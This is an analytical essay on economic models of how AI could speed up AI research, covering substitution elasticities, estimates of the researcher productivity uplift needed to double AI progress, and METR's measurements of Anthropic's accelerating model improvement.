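Tadepalli estimates g_H from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses to measure it. If these lengths are typical of research, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains. About half of the horizon's growth comes from software rather than compute. Software alone would therefore shrink the human share by roughly two thirds a year, compared with Jones and Tonetti's estimate of 2% a year for the US economy since 1950.

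The capability return is estimated at 3.45 and the efficiency return at 1.07. In simulations that cover the uncertainty in the inputs, both exceed 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak. The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of cases, so in this model a shortage of efficient AI labor seems more likely to prevent an explosion than a shortage of human researchers.

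That conclusion depends heavily on using task length to measure difficulty. Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every task below a certain length and none above it. But deciding which methods go into a large training run might take an experienced researcher an afternoon and still be harder for AI than a week of coding. If AI still can't do a few short tasks for years, the human share will stop shrinking long before the horizon stops growing. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model also omits experiment compute. So in the 49% of cases where AI labor could replace human labor fast enough for an explosion, a shortage of experiments could still prevent one.

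The efficiency condition may also matter less in the near future than the result suggests, because it describes the long run, after the human share has become tiny. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reaches expert level and costs no more to run than today's systems, a leading company could use its present chips to do the work of millions of researchers. The company could then automate many more tasks before it ran short of AI labor, so progress might accelerate dramatically for a while even if the efficiency return were below 1.

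### How much does the strength of the bottleneck matter?

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) examines research in general, including fields such as drug development. (Charles Jones, who wrote the work on weak links, is a different economist. Both were coauthors, with Aghion, of the 2019 paper on AI and growth.) In the 2025 paper's model, progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks depend on each other. The parameter θ describes how strongly the tasks depend on each other. It corresponds to ρ elsewhere, so σ = 1/(1−θ).

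The model assumes a fixed research budget that a laboratory can move between people and machines. The table assumes that machines account for a third of spending and become infinitely good at everything they do. It shows how many times faster progress would initially be, depending on how many of people's current tasks the machines also take over. Jones uses θ = −1 in most examples, and the last column applies the same formula to a weaker bottleneck.

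| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | θ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | θ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 9 | 27 |
| 90% | 225 | 3,375 |

However intelligent AI is, it has to take over about half of people's research tasks before a tenfold acceleration becomes possible with a strong bottleneck, and about 30% with the weaker one. Jones also considers what happens if AI improves only half of the machines' tasks, because the others need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators. At θ = −1, infinite intelligence then makes progress 1.44 times as fast, instead of 2.25 times. Experiment compute limits AI research in the same way as this equipment, so the figures in the table are too high for a company whose compute is limited.

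The best evidence for θ = −1 comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which found θ below 0 in every one of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a typical value near −1. But the study measured the effect of varying the people in a team, and AI may combine with people differently. Jones also cites Amdahl's law as an example of θ = −1. That comparison is misleading because the budget in this model can move between tasks. Under Amdahl's law, infinite speed on a third of the work gives a speedup of 1.5, compared with 2.25 in Jones's main example, so the bottleneck would be stronger if research followed that law.

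Tadepalli's results seem to contradict Jones's. Learning the exact value of σ would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 45% for the growth rate of AI efficiency. σ matters little here because the human share shrinks so fast in Tadepalli's baseline. Even at σ = 0, where other work can't make up for a missing task, the capability return would be 1.35, still above the threshold. So σ has a large effect on how much faster research goes at a given level of automation, but little effect on whether progress keeps accelerating if automation advances quickly. It would matter much more if automation were slow. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for how much work each doubling of the horizon automates, a σ of 0 would lower the capability return to about 0.5.

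In METR's forecasting model, changing labor's weight relative to compute had only a modest effect on the date of 99% automation, because the model assumes that both grow quickly. The speed of automation mattered more. The date moved past 2036 only if AI had to become more than 37 times as efficient to go from automating 50% of tasks to 73%. Stronger diminishing returns also delayed the date, but even with a β of 0.9 it was around 2034.

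METR fixed the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute (σ) at 1 and did not test other values. It argues that this hardly matters, because the ratio of labor to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 in its simulations. That is roughly right if the true value is close to 1. If labor grew a hundredfold while compute stayed the same, and the two had equal weight, research would go 10 times as fast at σ = 1 and 6.7 times as fast at the AI Futures Model's 0.87, but only about twice as fast at σ = 0.5.

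In the original AI Futures Model, the main uncertainty about when the Automated Coder would arrive was how to extrapolate the time horizon. Changing one parameter in that extrapolation could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Bottlenecks matter more after that milestone, so experiment compute may have a large effect on later progress even if it has little effect on when AI takes over coding. The forecasters' 90% range for the pace of research with unlimited coding labor is 2 to about 200 times the original pace. A value at the low end could by itself stretch the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence to more than six and a half years, compared with about five in the median simulation.

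### Bottlenecks that weaken a feedback loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid choosing a single formula for research. They draw AI progress as a network in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Progress can accelerate without more chips or people if

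r · a · c > 1

where r is the returns to research effort, a is how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities, and c is how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms.

In this framework, a bottleneck gradually weakens a link in the loop. If people still have to do some of the research, or if experiments are scarce, *a* falls as AI improves, because further capability adds less to research. A shortage of training data reduces *c* instead, as does a shortage of training compute if the new algorithms work only at large scale. The loop can therefore be strong enough to accelerate progress today but too weak to do so a year later.

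If training a model requires two processes and AI can improve only one, Amdahl's law limits the total gain. Some processes also have natural limits. Software that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Extrapolating from AI's contribution during the spurt would greatly overestimate its later contribution.

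Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's present strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithms and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1, and they estimate c at about 6.5. With these values, the loop can sustain itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

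Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If staff went from no speedup to the fourfold speedup they reported in a survey, each point sped up their work by about 9%. The loop would then be too weak, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

This conclusion could change because the inputs are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, r rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% that each point adds. However, the fourfold speedup is probably an overestimate, and it applies only to researchers' work. If that work has a weight of one third in research effort and compute makes up the rest, each point adds only about 3%, which is below even the lower threshold. These gains are also averages over 16 points, so if most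 of the gain came from the last few points, the loop could be much stronger with the newest models.

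## How much faster must researchers work for AI progress to double?

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if AI is plausibly the cause, as a sign of danger. Several people have calculated how much labor uplift a doubling would take, with answers ranging from 3.5x to 40x. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI had raised their own output about fourfold. If that was their true labor uplift, the company was either close to the threshold or far from it, depending on which answer is right.

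| Estimate | What doubles | Labor uplift needed | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | Software progress | 3.5 | Leaves out the growth of training runs |
| Redwood Research | AI progress, when the speedup begins | 5.3 | Counts software as two thirds of AI progress |
| AI Futures Model, according to Redwood Research | AI progress | About 8 | Similar formula with different constants |
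| Cotra | AI progress, after several months at the faster pace | About 10 | Includes diminishing returns |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Overall progress | About 40 | Unpublished estimate of how much progress depends on researchers |

### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a Cobb-Douglas formula:

software speedup = (labor uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

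The exponents add up to 1, so if researchers worked three times as fast and had three times the experiment compute, software would improve three times as fast. If only the researchers speed up, the gain is smaller. If they worked four times as fast with the same compute, software would improve 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast.

Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which don't speed up, so

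AI progress speedup = 2/3 × software speedup + 1/3

With a software speedup of 2.15, this gives the 1.75 that Redwood Research reports. To double AI progress, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3.

Kwa uses the same exponents to calculate the labor uplift needed to double software progress, rather than overall AI progress. The result is 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, which would make overall AI progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa compares the 3.5 with Anthropic's threshold, but that threshold concerns overall progress, so Greenblatt's 5.3 is the better comparison. Kwa also estimates from Anthropic's code output that labor uplift was about 2.8. By Greenblatt's formula, this would make software progress nearly 1.8 times as fast and overall AI progress 1.5 times as fast.

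Kwa worries that such a threshold could come too late, because it counts only AI's contribution. If experiment compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, the total input to research would be 5.1 times as high by the time AI's contribution reached a doubling. But some of that extra input would only offset diminishing returns, so software wouldn't improve 5.1 times as fast.

The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible too. The table shows how much this changes the result.

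| Exponent on labor | Uplift that doubles software progress | Uplift that doubles AI progress | AI progress at an uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 times as fast |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.8 times as fast |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 1.3 times as fast |

Software's share of progress matters less. The uplift needed would rise from 5.3 to 7.4 if that share were half instead of two thirds, and would fall to 4.4 if it were 80%.

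Greenblatt's formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution σ of 1 between labor and experiment compute, which Greenblatt thinks is roughly right as long as neither input grows more than about thirtyfold. In a CES function with the same weights, lowering σ to 0.7, the manufacturing estimate, raises the uplift needed from 5.3 to 8. At σ = 0.5, no uplift is enough, because even infinitely fast researchers would make software improve only 2.2 times as fast and AI progress only 1.8 times as fast.

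Greenblatt describes the formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and understands that the full model would require an uplift of about 8. Using that model's σ of 0.87 in the formula raises the required uplift only from 5.3 to 5.9. If labor and compute also had equal weights, the figure would be 7.2. Small differences in the constants could therefore account for most of the gap between 5.3 and 8, without any deep disagreement about bottlenecks.

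### Why the uplift has to keep growing

Cotra starts with METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have been improving about twice as fast as before, and reasons backward to how much faster the researchers must be working.

If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, all of the acceleration must come from software. By Greenblatt's method, software must then improve about 2.5 times as fast if it accounts for two thirds of progress, or about 3 times as fast if it accounts for half. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

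Researchers also need experiments. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so each gets an exponent of 0.5. The labor uplift must then be the square of the software speedup, or between 4 and 9.

That would be enough to start the acceleration but not to maintain it. Faster progress brings diminishing returns sooner, while the number of people grows no faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising. Since Anthropic's progress has been faster for several months, Cotra estimates that the uplift must now be about 10, but says it could be substantially higher or lower.

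The standard equation for software progress shows how quickly this requirement grows. The table uses Greenblatt's exponents and assumes that software efficiency would have tripled each year without AI's help, that it now improves 2.5 times as fast, and that compute keeps growing at its usual rate. Here r is the returns to research effort.

| Time at double the old pace of AI progress | Uplift needed if r = 1.9 | Uplift needed if r = 1.5 | Uplift needed if r = 1.2 |
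|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 months | 7.8 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 6 months | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| 12 months | 26 | 39 | 64 |

Cotra's figure of 10 corresponds to roughly three to five months in this table. A single number becomes less useful the longer the faster pace lasts. A company whose uplift reached 5.3 and stayed there would see AI progress double and then slow down again.

Extra compute would reduce the uplift needed to double AI progress. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its usual growth would provide, an uplift of 3 would initially be enough. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them. Some of the acceleration would then come from the added compute, and Cotra's estimate of the uplift would be too high.

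Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 fits well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say they now get about 12 times as much done with internal models. But these reports fit an uplift of 5 about as well, because people tend to overestimate their own uplift. In April, when staff reported a factor of 4, Greenblatt guessed the true figure was about 1.55. If staff now exaggerate in the same proportion, a reported 12 means a true uplift of about 4.7. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make AI progress 1.9 times as fast, before any diminishing returns.

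The calculation also magnifies any error in the measured speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. By Greenblatt's formula, the low end requires an uplift of 2 and the high end an uplift of 12. Someone who knows only that progress has "roughly doubled" therefore can't infer much about how fast the researchers are working.

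### Where could Anthropic's 40 come from?

The highest figure is about 40x, based on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic described its tests of the model. Technical staff estimated their productivity uplift at about 4x on average. Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", and gave the need for compute as one reason.

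By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 40 would make AI progress more than five times as fast, though Greenblatt doesn't trust the formula at uplifts that high. Greenblatt was therefore very skeptical of Anthropic's statement and asked the company to publish its model or have outsiders review it. Kwa couldn't assess the method either, because Anthropic hadn't published it.

At least two assumptions would produce a figure near 40. Anthropic may believe that progress depends less on researchers than Greenblatt thinks it does. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, an exponent of about 0.25 on labor gives 40. Anthropic may instead believe that labor and compute are strong complements. With Greenblatt's weights, a σ of about 0.55 also gives 40.

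Diminishing returns could explain the gap without either of these assumptions. The system card describes the threshold as roughly "compressing two years of AI R&D progress into one", and mentions that returns to research effort diminish over time. To meet this description, a company would have to keep up the faster pace for a year. In the table above, with r at 1.5, the uplift needed after 12 months is 39. Greenblatt's 5.3 would then be the uplift needed at the start of the year and Anthropic's 40 the uplift needed at the end, so the two might disagree very little. This is a guess about Anthropic's reasoning, but it requires no unusual values.

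Anthropic may also have meant 40 on the scale of its own survey, in which case, as Greenblatt acknowledges, the statement could be reasonable. Anthropic had asked employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. An answer of 4 doesn't mean the company worked four times as fast. If most employees finish their own tasks in a quarter of the time but then wait for the same reviewer, each can truthfully report a large gain while the company's output hardly changes. People who have just received a new model may think mainly of the tasks it has sped up and overlook those that now take most of their time.

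Suppose the true uplift is now 12, as staff report. With an exponent of 0.25, AI progress would be about 1.6 times as fast. With Greenblatt's 0.55, it would initially be almost three times as fast. METR's estimate of about 2 lies between these figures, and its range includes both, so it doesn't show which exponent is right. But the estimate makes it less plausible that progress doubles only at an uplift of 40, unless extra compute caused much of the acceleration or staff underestimate how much AI helps them.

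The choice of figure also affects when a company should take precautions. In April, Anthropic treated the figure of 40 as a reason to think the threshold was far off. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed its early warning threshold. A safety policy that relies on an uplift figure should therefore specify whether the doubling must last or only begin.

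Anthropic and its critics agree that doubling researchers' productivity would not double AI progress. By Greenblatt's formula, software would improve about 1.5 times as fast, and AI would progress only 1.3 times as fast.

### Why ten times the staff doesn't count as an uplift of 10

Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which ten days pass for every day outside. A researcher in the bubble can make ten attempts, learning from each failure before trying again, in the time an ordinary researcher needs for one. Ten ordinary researchers can make ten attempts at once, but none can learn from the others' results before starting. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

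Parallel labor therefore needs a discount before it goes into the formulas. In an earlier *Appendix* on algorithmic improvement and labor production, Greenblatt raised the number of parallel workers to the power of 0.7, so having ten times as many workers is equivalent to making the original workers five times faster. The AI Futures Model uses a stronger discount, roughly a square root, so the same increase is equivalent to making them a little over three times faster.

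| Labor uplift | Equivalent staff, exponent 0.7 | Equivalent staff, square root |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 6 times as many | 12 times as many |
| 5.3 | 11 times as many | 28 times as many |
| 10 | 27 times as many | 100 times as many |

If we treated ten times the staff as an uplift of 10 in Greenblatt's formula, we would predict that AI progress goes 2.7 times as fast. With the discounts, we would predict between 1.6 and 1.9 times as fast.

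The same distinction applies to AI workers. Suppose a company replaces its AI agents with a tenth as many, each ten times as fast, so the total amount of text they generate stays the same. With the exponent of 0.7, their research output doubles. A company that counts only its agents, or the tokens they generate, would miss this gain.

### Why AI doing 90% of the work isn't an uplift of 10

When AI does 90% of the work, researchers get exactly ten times as much done only if the total is the same work they used to do, AI's part takes none of their time, and they do the remaining 10% no faster than before.

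This error can be large for coding. Redwood Research once guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce large amounts of code with very little value. Even if all of the code were useful and coding took half of researchers' time, having AI instantly write 90% of it would give a labor uplift of only 1.8 under Amdahl's law, making AI progress about 1.3 times as fast. Entering an uplift of 10, which is the speedup on coding alone, would again give AI progress 2.7 times as fast.

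A reader objected that developers are responsible for the code they add to a company's shared repositories, so Greenblatt's guess would imply that quality had fallen badly. But well-written code can still add little to research. Kwa describes colleagues at METR who used AI to diagram all the dependencies in a project, or to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. They wouldn't have done either by hand, but the code still raises AI's share of the total.

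The opposite error is also possible. If AI instantly did 90% of everything researchers used to do, labor uplift would be 10 with a σ of 0 between tasks, but 100 with a σ of 0.5. So "AI does 90% of the work" could mean an uplift below 2 or an uplift of 100, depending on which work people count and how much the rest depends on it.

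## What has been measured inside AI companies?

The cleanest way to measure labor uplift would be a randomized trial in which researchers use AI on randomly chosen tasks and work without it on the rest. No AI company appears to have published one, and METR has struggled to run one even with ordinary programmers. The available evidence comes from surveys, counts of code and the rate at which finished models improve. These figures can differ widely without contradicting each other, because surveys and code counts measure people's work, while the rate of model improvement measures AI progress.

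### Why randomized trials stopped working

In 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Kwa recalls that the programmers afterwards believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial used models from early 2025, so the slowdown is now only of historical interest, but the gap between the programmers' estimates and the measured effect is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

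METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer models, and explained in February 2026 why the results were no longer reliable. Many programmers didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. For example, if AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five, a trial that includes only the second five finds no effect. Time had also become hard to measure because someone with three agents working on three tasks can't easily say how long each one took. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up by then, but couldn't say by how much.

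METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value, because it expected people who work faster to use some of the time saved on less valuable work. The median answers were that AI made people 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. When asked the same question about each date, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Their answers were broadly consistent with each other, but that does not show they were accurate. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew how badly the programmers in the 2025 trial had misjudged themselves.

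Surveys by AI companies have further problems. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that there was very little danger of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In its review, METR (2026) gave the survey little weight because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

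The figure of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October 2026 has even weaker support. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

### What eight times as much code implies

Counting code has an advantage over surveying people because it reflects what they chose to do rather than how they felt about it. Kwa's calculation starts with Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that they divide their time to get the most research done.

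With half of the time on coding, the earlier formula for people who can move their time gives a labor uplift of

U = [0.5·g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1))

Here g is how many times faster an hour of coding has become. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g. But the increase in code output, M, equals g multiplied by the change in time spent coding, which gives a second equation:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

For any value of σ, the two equations determine g and U. The table gives Kwa's results for M = 8 and the same calculation for M = 45, a later figure from Anthropic.

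| σ | M = 8: coding speedup | M = 8: time spent coding | M = 8: labor uplift | M = 45: coding speedup | M = 45: time spent coding | M = 45: labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 550 | 4% | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 | 116 | 19% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | 45 | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 23 | 96% | 12 |

If researchers produce eight times as much code (M = 8), the uplift is about 2.8, nearly regardless of σ. When σ is low, researchers respond to faster coding by moving to other work, so they would produce that much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also free a lot of their time. When σ is high, extra code is worth more to them, so they spend more time on it, and a modest speedup is enough to explain the output. These two effects happen to cancel almost exactly at M = 8.

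The same figure rules out strict complementarity (σ = 0) between coding and other research work, where researchers want only as much code as their other work can use. Even if coding took no time, they would have twice as many hours for the other work, so they would need only twice as much code. At σ = 0.3, they could produce eight times as much code only if coding were about 114 times as fast and took up just 3.5% of their time. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

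This is evidence against the strictest version of Amdahl's law, at least within the work researchers do themselves. It doesn't measure the elasticity between researchers and experiment compute, which probably matters more for how fast AI can progress.

The main doubt is whether the new code is as valuable as the old. AI may speed up low-stakes code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. When Kwa assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, the estimated uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

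AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the right correction is to divide by 1.83, Anthropic's code output has grown 4.4-fold, and the uplift is about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI was already writing most of the code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, yet it rose to 5.8 times the old level in early 2026.

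Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa argues that it can't be worthless, since people still spend time on it. If AI makes such code 25 times as fast to write, a person who chooses to write it must think it worth at least a 25th as much as the code they would otherwise write by hand. This assumes that people choose sensibly, but they may code with AI more than their research needs because it is fun.

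Two smaller factors could raise or lower the estimate. Anthropic averages over everyone who has merged code in the past year, so the average changes if salespeople start coding or occasional contributors stop. If AI also makes other research work even 1.3 times as fast, the uplift at σ = 1 rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

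### From eight times to forty-five

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The earlier eightfold increase was relative to the average over 2021 to 2024 and covered all active contributors rather than only engineers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Engineers probably use coding agents more than other staff do, which would make their increase larger.

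If we take the 45 at face value, the uplift is √45, or about 6.7, at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5 the two equations reduce to

U + 45·√U = 90

which gives an uplift of about 3.7. The result now depends heavily on σ, because the two effects that cancelled at M = 8 no longer do so. At σ = 1, a small change in σ affects the estimate about forty times as much as it did before.

Much of the code behind the new figure probably adds little. Kwa's measure grew 2.3-fold and then 1.4-fold in successive quarters, so a real 5.6-fold jump in the next would be surprising. Correcting for wordiness by the same factor as before lowers the range to between 3.5 and 5. If the full jump were real, Kwa's reasoning would also raise the lower limit on σ to 0.7, because a σ of 0.5 would mean that coding had become 550 times as fast and took only 4% of researchers' time. Counts of code will probably become less informative as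 agents write more of it and people read less of it.

By Greenblatt's formula, uplifts of 3.7 and 6.7 would initially make AI progress 1.7 and 2.2 times as fast. METR's measurement of Anthropic's models falls between the two.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked inside Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team had scores for unreleased models but didn't use the models. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that AI companies give it access and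 free tokens.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated unreleased models by when most employees could start using them. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa points out that the estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. When the analysis includes models from all developers, the estimate is 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also progressed slowly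 for a period before late 2025, which makes its later pace look more impressive.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They based this partly on evidence that readers can't see. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other companies go faster.

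Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no change in the trend. The newer, unreleased internal models are hard to reconcile with that. A commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a new slope, and the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. So perhaps a third of the apparent increase in slope was a one-time gain, but an acceleration remains.

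A more serious objection is that AI agents may not have caused Anthropic's acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, observes that the slope of the same index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. That earlier acceleration came mainly from OpenAI, which had begun using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason before they answer. Nobody credited it to AI agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's trend shows only one break, of about the same size, in late 2025, and the company may simply have made the same change a year later.

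METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But it attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, with a subjective estimate of perhaps 80%. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A new training method should make the trend steeper but steady, whereas research that AI speeds up more and more should make the trend keep getting steeper. One year of noisy scores is too short to distinguish these patterns.

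METR also looked for bottlenecks and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is probably the most important finding for the argument about weakest-link tasks, but it is one of the hardest to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Outsiders can't see which steps came closest to limiting research, or why METR thought they wouldn't.

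The finding is also easy to overstate, because a step can hold research back without preventing it from getting faster. If researchers really work several times as fast while models improve only twice as fast, something already offsets much of the gain. METR concludes that it won't offset all of the next gain. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff described "signs of life".

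### How forecasters did

Most people who made forecasts expected less than this. METR's 2025 panel of AI experts and professional-level forecasters estimated the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029. The typical expert put it at about one in five, and the forecasters put it lower. The pace hasn't tripled, but a doubling by 2026 is well ahead of what those estimates suggest.

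In a forecast made nearer the time, Greenblatt expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, Mowshowitz recalls. Anthropic came closer, putting the speedup at 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speedup, but less than twofold. The company was less sure in the private version, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Mowshowitz judges that events are running several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had considered extreme.

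Greenblatt forecast the speedup from AI alone, so a fair comparison has to leave out other causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation with the estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers, gives about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's range. Forecasters therefore probably underestimated the speedup, but the published numbers don't prove that they were far wrong.

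They also don't show why. Forecasters may have overestimated how much scarce compute and human judgment would hold research back, or they may have been right about that but underestimated how quickly AI would speed up researchers.

### How much did extra compute contribute?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Tadepalli points out that experiment compute could still have contributed, since a company has good reason to increase it when its researchers get faster. By Greenblatt's formula, if the price of compute stays constant, a company whose researchers become K times as productive should also use K times as much experiment compute. AI and extra compute then contribute in the ratio 55 to 45, the ratio of the exponents on labor and compute. Splitting METR's 80% in that ratio would give AI 44% of the acceleration and extra compute 36%, with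 other causes making up the remaining 20%.

One researcher told METR in an interview that they were "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. METR reported no significant shortage of experiment compute in the coming year. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can buy or reassign more.

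We can test the argument by calculating how much extra compute it requires. To double the pace of AI progress, software must improve about 2.5 times as fast. The table shows which combinations of labor uplift and experiment compute would achieve this, according to Greenblatt's formula. The fourth column assumes that experiment compute would otherwise have grown fourfold in a year.

| Labor uplift | Experiment compute relative to its usual trend | AI's share of the combined effect | Growth in experiment compute over the year |
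|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 times | 55% | 10-fold |
| 3.7 | 1.5 times | 79% | 6-fold |
| 5.3 | No increase | 100% | 4-fold |

The first row is Tadepalli's case, which requires a remarkable amount of compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) estimates that the company's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year. If the past year was typical, experiment compute could have grown tenfold only if its share of the total rose two and a half times, for example from 30% to 75%. Anthropic's revenue was also growing very quickly then, so serving customers took more chips too. The second row requires much less compute, and it also matches the lower estimate of uplift from the 45-fold increase in code.

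This makes an AI share of well over half more plausible than Tadepalli allows, but doesn't establish it. Spending is an imperfect guide to the number of chips, growth over the past year may have differed from the average, and Anthropic doesn't publish how much compute goes to experiments. The table also leaves out diminishing returns, which would require more labor or more compute in every row. The exponents are guesses too, and if labor's were 0.7 instead of 0.55, even Tadepalli's method would put AI's share at 56%.

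Tadepalli considers whether extra compute was expensive. According to Barlark, AI's share would reach 80% if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the adjustment that would have paid off. Tadepalli finds both unlikely. Market rents for AI chips haven't risen that steeply. But a company that takes chips from paying customers also loses revenue and perhaps the customers themselves, so the cost of moving compute to research could rise much faster than the rent.

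Both shares can be right, because part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic would have added no extra compute without AI, then AI caused the whole 80%, including the part that came from running more experiments. But someone who wants to slow research down needs to know what would happen if a regulator capped experiment compute, and in Tadepalli's version the cap would remove nearly half of that 80%.

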